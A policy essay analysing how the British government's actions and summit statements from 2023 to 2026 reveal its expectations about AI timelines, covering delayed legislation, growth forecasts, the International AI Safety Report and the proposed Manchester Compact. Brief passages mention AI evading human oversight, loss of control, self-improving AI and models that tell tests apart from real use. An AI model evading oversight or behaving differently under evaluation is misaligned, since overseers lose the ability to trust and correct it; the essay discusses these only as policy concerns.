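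In its response to Clifford, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology maintained the pledge, saying it would consult on a law to protect people from the critical risks of "the next generation of the most powerful AI models". It also intended to give AISI a basis in statute, and set a delivery date of spring 2025. The wording gives a rare hint about timing, because it linked the risks that needed a law to the next generation of models rather than a distant one. A year later, the AI safety section of the department's progress report mentioned neither the consultation nor AISI's legal status.

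By the autumn of 2026 ministers were reconsidering whether AI needed further regulation. A government spokesperson said that the existing framework might not always be sufficient "as AI capabilities develop" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to the MP Liam Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

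In October ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham later acknowledged that the bill did not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

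*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. AISI had no legal right of access to models, companies had no duty to report incidents, and ministers had no power to halt a dangerous system.

The gap most relevant to timelines is the lack of controls on how companies train AI and use it internally before release. If AI speeds up AI research, the most important systems may do months of work inside a company before anyone else sees them. A law that applied only at release would not cover that work.

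Burnham told MPs on 30 November that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill. He accepted, however, that the pace of technology might require some safeguards before the G20 summit of November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government still had no timetable for a bill.

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further and told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He said that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Byrne disagreed,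 saying Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds does not run AI strategy, but he is a cabinet minister, he was speaking on a prominent television programme, and his position was consistent with Burnham's. More than two years after the King's Speech, the promised law did not exist and the government had no date for it.

### Did the turn to growth show disbelief?

The argument that it did has three premises:

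1. A government that expected AI to become extremely powerful within a few years would control it before promoting it.
2. From January 2025 the British government promoted AI and postponed controls.
3. A belief that progress would be slow explains this better than anything else does.

Ministers expanded testing while postponing legal controls. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, and by January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers. The department also guaranteed it a share of public computing power. The government would have had little reason to pay for this if it had thought AI was about to plateau.

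The claim that short timelines should lead to early controls has some merit, because delay is riskier when AI improves quickly. If AI's time horizon had doubled every five months between the King's Speech and Reynolds's interview 29 months later, it would have grown more than 50-fold. At that rate, waiting another year for an international agreement would allow a further fivefold increase. A minister confident that AGI would arrive by 2028 should have found that alarming.

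But a minister with short timelines might also have decided against a British law. Foreign companies will build the most advanced AI whatever Parliament does, and Clifford argued that Britain would have more influence over the technology if it had a stake in it. Reynolds objected that a law could drive companies away. The faster frontier models improve, the more Britain would lose if companies withheld them, and the harder it would be for AISI to measure their dangers. This reasoning could be mistaken, since Reynolds did not show that companies would leave, but it does not depend on slow progress.

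The growth plan also has a simpler explanation: Britain needed the money. Clifford mentioned the country's "tight fiscal situation", and his Plan was meant to serve the government's main economic goal. The OECD's *Policy Navigator* records that when ministers commissioned the Plan, they had in mind an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year.

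Decisions about supercomputers are also weak evidence of ministers' views on timelines. According to techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the new government first paused funding for a planned exascale machine. In 2025 it committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Changing budgets and priorities are a more plausible reason for this reversal than ministers expecting slow AI progress in 2024 and fast progress a year later.

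Kyle commissioned the growth plan six months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so American pressure cannot explain it. Ministers were also still promising a law on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. American pressure better explains what happened next. In February, Vice President JD Vance criticised AI safety efforts at the Paris summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement, and Kyle renamed AISI a few days later. The promised consultation then disappeared from view. Reynolds's interview is the most direct evidence, because he said that access to frontier models, most of them American, was a reason not to legislate. But he spoke in December 2026, and ministers may have had other reasons in 2025.

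The delay is weak evidence of what ministers believed, because it has several good explanations. If, to use invented numbers, a government with short timelines had a 60% chance of delaying the bill and one with long timelines had a 70% chance, someone who started out thinking the two kinds of government equally likely would put the chance of short timelines at about 46% (0.6 ÷ 1.3) after seeing the delay. Both chances are set high because the economic and diplomatic motives for delay were strong in either case. The documents are stronger evidence, and they consistently describe rapid progress as likely. They still need some discount, because anyone asking for investment in AI has a motive to say that AI will improve quickly.

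### Growth forecasts and the faster scenarios

Official economic estimates treat AI as important but not revolutionary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used a range from the OECD, which expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over ten years. By the end of that period, the economy would be about 4% to 14% larger than without AI, and the higher figure is worth around £400 billion.

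Clifford had also used the £400 billion figure, but expected it by 2030, only five years after his Plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's footnote to his claim cites a report on Google's impact in Britain. The committee's slower estimate comes from a source with less stake in the answer than Google has.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body whose forecasts ministers must use in the Budget, has been more cautious still. In November 2025 it cut its assumption for medium-term annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1%. That figure covers everything that affects productivity, including AI. If AI alone added 1.3 points, as in the OECD's highest estimate, the rest of the economy would have to become less productive each year for the OBR's figure to be right.

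GO-Science's hopeful scenario includes growth of up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. Adding the OECD's highest estimate to the OBR's 1% gives productivity growth of 2.3%, and a larger workforce could make up some of the difference. The most optimistic economic estimates are therefore fairly close to the scenario, but the forecast behind the Budget is well below it.

The OBR and the Treasury can use a low forecast without rejecting the faster scenarios. Overestimating growth is riskier than underestimating it, because if a chancellor spends the proceeds of growth that never comes, the country is left with more debt. The OBR also has to forecast the public finances with one central set of numbers, and GO-Science gave it no probabilities for weighing a take-off.

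The government's jobs policy is harder to reconcile with GO-Science's scenarios. In the two most disruptive ones, the economy does well while unemployment reaches or exceeds recession levels. The government raises much of its revenue from wages, so a forecast that is right about growth could still be badly wrong about tax receipts and benefit spending. Being cautious about public finances would mean preparing for that too. The government's main response so far, training 10 million workers to use AI, is most useful if those workers keep their jobs.

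In January 2026 the government created the Future of Work Unit. Experts from business and trade unions advise it on how AI is affecting the labour market, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted it to provide timely advice on when to introduce new policies. The government also planned an AI Economics Institute. Such bodies make sense for a government that is unsure how soon AI will displace workers, and creating them does not commit ministers to any date. But they help only if displacement is gradual enough for officials to notice it, design a response and carry it out. In the take-off scenario, where AI overtakes experts from 2029, officials might not have enough time.

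The 2026 Budget put more money into addressing risks that already exist. The Prime Minister's Office described £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. It did not say how much would go to each.

The extra money for frontier testing suggests that the government expected frontier models to keep becoming more dangerous over the next few years, since AISI would need less of it if new models were going to be much like the old ones. The cyber defence money is weaker evidence, because criminals can already use existing models, so defence would be worth paying for even if AI never improved again. The Budget also came before Burnham's public warning about self-improving AI, so the funding was not simply meant to back up a speech he had already made. The spending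 does not show when the government expected AGI, because it is equally consistent with 2029 and 2045.

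## Timing in the international statements Britain has sponsored

Britain has hosted or backed several international summit texts since 2023. Every signatory government had to accept the wording, so these texts show what British diplomats could get other countries to say about the timing of advanced AI, which may be much less than the diplomats themselves believed. The lack of a date in a summit text is therefore even weaker evidence of British views than the lack of one in a speech by a minister, who can speak for Britain alone.

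### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government published the main text of the 2023 summit as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it, as did the European Union. They called AI's rate of change "rapid and uncertain" and said it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of ways to address them.

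The signatories called understanding urgent but did not say the same of restrictions. Their wording also suits different expectations about timing, since a government that expected AGI by 2028 could point to "rapid" and one that expected progress to stall could point to "uncertain".

The Declaration does not commit its signatories to any view about when AI will reach a particular level of capability. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the only future date it gives is 2024, when the signatories promise to meet again. The only capability level it refers to is that of "today's most advanced models", which changes as models improve. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that there was no agreed way to determine whether a model was "frontier".

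The signatories were firmer about the direction of AI progress than about its timing. They promised to keep up their understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which assumed that AI would improve. They also accepted that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Getting the United States and China to agree on that was an achievement, but a government could sign the statement and still think such harm was fifty years away.

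Britain was more specific about timing when it wrote alone. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) predicted that companies would release "considerably more powerful models" the following year, and reported that participants saw a "narrow window" for action. The prediction is the closest thing to a dated forecast in the summit's texts. It doesn't describe what the new models would be able to do, though the first reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, arguably confirmed it. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government stated that the capabilities of powerful AI "will only increase".

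### What the roundtable chairs recorded

The chairs of the summit's roundtables also summarised their discussions. The UK government published the first day's summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), in its role as host, not as a statement of policy. No government had to sign them, so they could include disagreements that the Declaration left out.

Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired the group on loss of control. Its members thought current models posed no existential risk, and were unsure whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. But they thought the evidence was too weak to rule out an existential threat from future models. They suggested that governments might need to act in the near term, perhaps even by pausing some frontier development. The Declaration does not mention the group's doubt or a possible pause.

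A group on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concluded that frontier AI was already far beyond what many had predicted a few years earlier and that more surprises were very likely. Governments that believed this had an honest reason, as well as a diplomatic one, to leave dates out of the Declaration.

The tightest deadline came from the group chaired by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, which wanted companies to have better safety policies "in months, not years". The group did not estimate when dangerous systems would arrive. Its members were still debating how far developers should scale up AI's capabilities, and whether they had any choice.

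The summaries of the second day, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023), cover a session on international priorities for the five years to 2028. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired it. The week before, GO-Science had reported that several people at frontier laboratories thought AGI was possible from 2028. Dowden's summary covers trust, skills and public services, but doesn't mention how capable AI might become in those five years. Participants may have discussed AGI without recording it, but Britain evidently did not make it the session's subject.

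### The International AI Safety Report

The most detailed account of timing to come out of Bletchley is an international scientific review. Britain announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the review and would provide its secretariat. It would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

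Bengio and his writers decide what goes in the report. Governments only nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not represent, or do not necessarily represent, the views of the governments that supported them. The report is still easily mistaken for a British government view because the Crown owns the copyright, AISI staff help to run the secretariat, and the first edition has a DSIT research number.

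The exceptions are the two forewords by ministers, neither of which gives a date. In January 2025 Peter Kyle and his French counterpart wrote that experts still disagreed about the trajectory of frontier AI. A year later Kanishka Narayan wrote that the pace of progress required an up-to-date, shared understanding of what AI could do.

In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), 96 experts led by Bengio concluded that progress in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Some thought that risks such as large-scale job losses and loss of control were decades away, while others expected harm to society as a whole within a few years. Some considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, while others considered it likely. This range of views is about as wide as the one GO-Science had reported in 2023, even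 though the group was much larger and more international.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), is more precise. It says the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. Elsewhere it puts the growth at about 3,000-fold if the recent trend of five times a year continues. At that rate, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five.

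They also included four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD had developed using expert advice and its own trial indicators of AI capability. The scenarios look much like those GO-Science published four months later.

| OECD scenario | AI in 2030 | Closest GO-Science trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | None |
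| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can correct some of its own errors | Progress slows |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month | Progress continues |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Progress takes off, with AI ahead of experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Bengio and colleagues treated a plateau as plausible, whereas GO-Science had no scenario in which AI stayed roughly as it was. GO-Science's most advanced scenario also went slightly further than the OECD's. British officials were therefore working with scenarios of faster progress than the international ones. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and GO-Science had several more months of results.

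Unlike GO-Science, Bengio and colleagues also reported probabilities. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record. The estimate rose to 18% for a world in which AI was better than human researchers at month-long research projects. (This must be the superforecasters' figure, because the specialists had started at 20%.)

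Making six years of progress in two would be a threefold acceleration. Nine months after the report came out, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged up to threefold. An outcome that superforecasters had thought quite unlikely therefore no longer looked far-fetched, although a speed-up at one company would have to last two years to count.

Other parts of the second edition went out of date sooner. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and calculated that, if the trend continued, it would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028. By mid-2026 AISI had measured an 80% time horizon of 14 hours for cyber tasks when models were given a large amount of computing power. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had begun publishing updates between editions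 because one report a year could not keep up.

By then, political support had narrowed for the process Britain set up to agree on what the leading AI models could do. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first edition, but the United States, whose companies build most of those models, is missing from the list of countries that nominated members for the second. China is listed for both editions.

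### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Britain co-hosted the next summit with South Korea in May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the European Union referred to AI's "unprecedented advancements" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which is no more specific about timing than the Bletchley Declaration.

Ministers went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, but not China. The signatories agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They would develop proposals "over the coming months", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reported that the thresholds might include a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help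 somebody make weapons of mass destruction.

A threshold of this kind provides only part of a timeline, because it specifies a level of capability without a date. It is more useful than the wording agreed at Bletchley because governments can agree on what to do once AI can help build a biological weapon, even if they disagree about when that will happen.

The companies at Seoul promised to publish their own risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Bengio welcomed the promises but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany them. Governments moved more slowly. Ahead of the French summit, the think tank CFG wrote in *AI risk thresholds* that many urgent problems still lacked action or coordination, despite general agreement that they mattered.

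In Paris in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. It denied following the Americans and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

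Britain's stated objection was that the text was too vague. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted in writing, was no clearer about how the world should govern AI. A wish to stay close to Washington probably also played a part, and it fits the renaming of AISI a few days later. Neither explanation involves a view of how fast AI would improve, so the refusal is not evidence of longer timelines.

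India held the next summit in February 2026. Common Dreams reported that its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration. Britain, the United States and China all did. Britain also brought the second edition of the safety report, in which Narayan's foreword looked forward to a summit that would shape AI for "humanity, inclusive growth and a sustainable future". Unlike his predecessors at Bletchley, he did not describe a narrow window for action, even though AI was by then far more capable.

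### The Manchester Compact

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. By 22 September 2026 he was proposing to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also wanted governments rather than technology companies to make the biggest decisions about AI, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

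On 30 November, the day he published AISI's letter on self-improving AI, the Prime Minister's Office gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
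- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham called for agreement on these "urgently", but none of them has a date or applies at a particular level of capability. No one can yet do the first, as AISI had just told him in its letter. Governments could adopt it as an aim, but if they made it a condition for releasing new models, they would have to stop the companies from releasing any now.

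AISI's part has a firmer timetable, as it is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments at Bletchley had promised to develop shared testing standards "in due course". Britain's 2026 timetable is more urgent, although it is offering the standards only for discussion.

Burnham will find it hard to get other governments to sign the Compact. On 2 September, less than three weeks before he first suggested it, G20 ministers adopted the American-backed Carolina Principles. Nair (2026), in *G20 Endorses US Deregulatory AI Framework in Carolina Principles*, reported that all the members, including Britain, China and Russia, had endorsed using existing regulation for each sector over new laws specific to AI. Ministers also announced an AI Prosperity Compact, and the opening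 lines of its text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), are about productivity, factories and small businesses. Burnham is asking the same governments to sign a second AI compact with a very different purpose.

Early accounts of how other governments have responded are not encouraging. A Politico story summarised by the Greek news site Enikos on 4 December described American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. It also raised the possibility of a "coalition of the willing". A smaller group might agree on stronger rules, but Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China to join. Most of the companies the guardrails are meant to restrain are in those two countries.

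The United States and China are also moving apart. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in the summer of 2026. The G20's history offers some hope. In *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, Turobov (2025) read nine years of G20 documents and found steady cooperation on AI despite the rivalry between members. But he found that the G20 managed this by deliberately keeping AI governance separate from great-power competition, which a compact on who controls the most powerful AI could hardly do.

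### Signing together without agreeing on dates

Suppose one government expects AGI in 2028, another in 2045 and another never. If Britain asked them to sign a statement predicting AGI by 2030, only the first would sign, but all three could sign one describing change as "rapid and uncertain". They could then meet every year, share test results and revise their views without having to admit a mistake.

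Supporters of the Bletchley summit valued this breadth. BFPG, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), argued that critics had missed the summit's one great success, which was including everyone who mattered, above all China. Robert Trager, in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), pointed to concrete results such as the safety institutes and Bengio's report. Britain did not need a common timeline to get either. Chatham House, in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), had not expected the meeting to produce a new regulatory framework, but thought it could be an important first step.

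The objection is that governments agree easily because they give up little. A state that expects AGI will never arrive can fund a conference and so keep its Bletchley promise to deepen its understanding. Another of the Oxford academics asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate harms that AI was already causing, and worried that talk of frontier AI gave them an excuse not to. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* makes a similar criticism of the Carolina Principles. It attributes China's signature to tactics rather than a shared philosophy, since both superpowers benefit from weak international rules.

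Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different uses of undated language. It worked well for setting up institutions, which are cheap and useful on almost any timeline. It works badly for restraining companies, which is expensive and which a government will accept only if it thinks the danger is close. Burnham wants the Compact to restrain companies to some extent, but with wording better suited to setting up institutions.

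The thresholds proposed at Seoul offer a way round this. Governments could agree, for example, that any developer whose AI completes month-long research projects unaided must admit outside inspectors. A country that expected this in 2027 could sign the same agreement as one that expected it in 2060, because inspections would start when an AI gained this ability and not before. The United States and China would have the most reason to refuse, because they are closest to the threshold and would face inspections first. Governments would also need a test that everyone trusted. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss the ability that should trigger inspections.

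### Calling for urgency without probabilities

Burnham needs other leaders to act sooner than they otherwise would, and they will want to know why. If governments agree on the Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027 and take another year to set up inspections, a sceptical foreign finance minister might ask how likely it is that anyone will need those inspections before the end of 2028. The minister might prefer to wait if the chance were 1%, but probably not if it were 20%. Britain's own papers don't provide an estimate, because GO-Science gave no likelihoods for its scenarios and AISI called itself highly uncertain.

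Britain could cite the 8% and 20% figures in the International AI Safety Report, a review that it commissioned and on which more than 30 countries and organisations had advisers. The figures are rough, come from a pilot study, and concern the speed of progress rather than any disaster. But even 8% is high enough to justify starting a negotiation that will take at least a year. Burnham would need to claim only that self-improving AI was too likely to ignore and that an agreement would take time to put in place, not that self-improving AI was probable.

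Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that argument alone can do much. They think rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. If they are right, Britain could not persuade the United States or China in advance by offering a probability estimate. The four guardrails and AISI's standards would still be worth drafting, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever text is ready.

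Measurements may persuade sceptics better than forecasts do. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, whose scientists could use it to repeat AISI's tests on the same models. An American or Chinese official who distrusts a British warning about the future might find it harder to dismiss a doubling time of under five months if their own institute had confirmed it.
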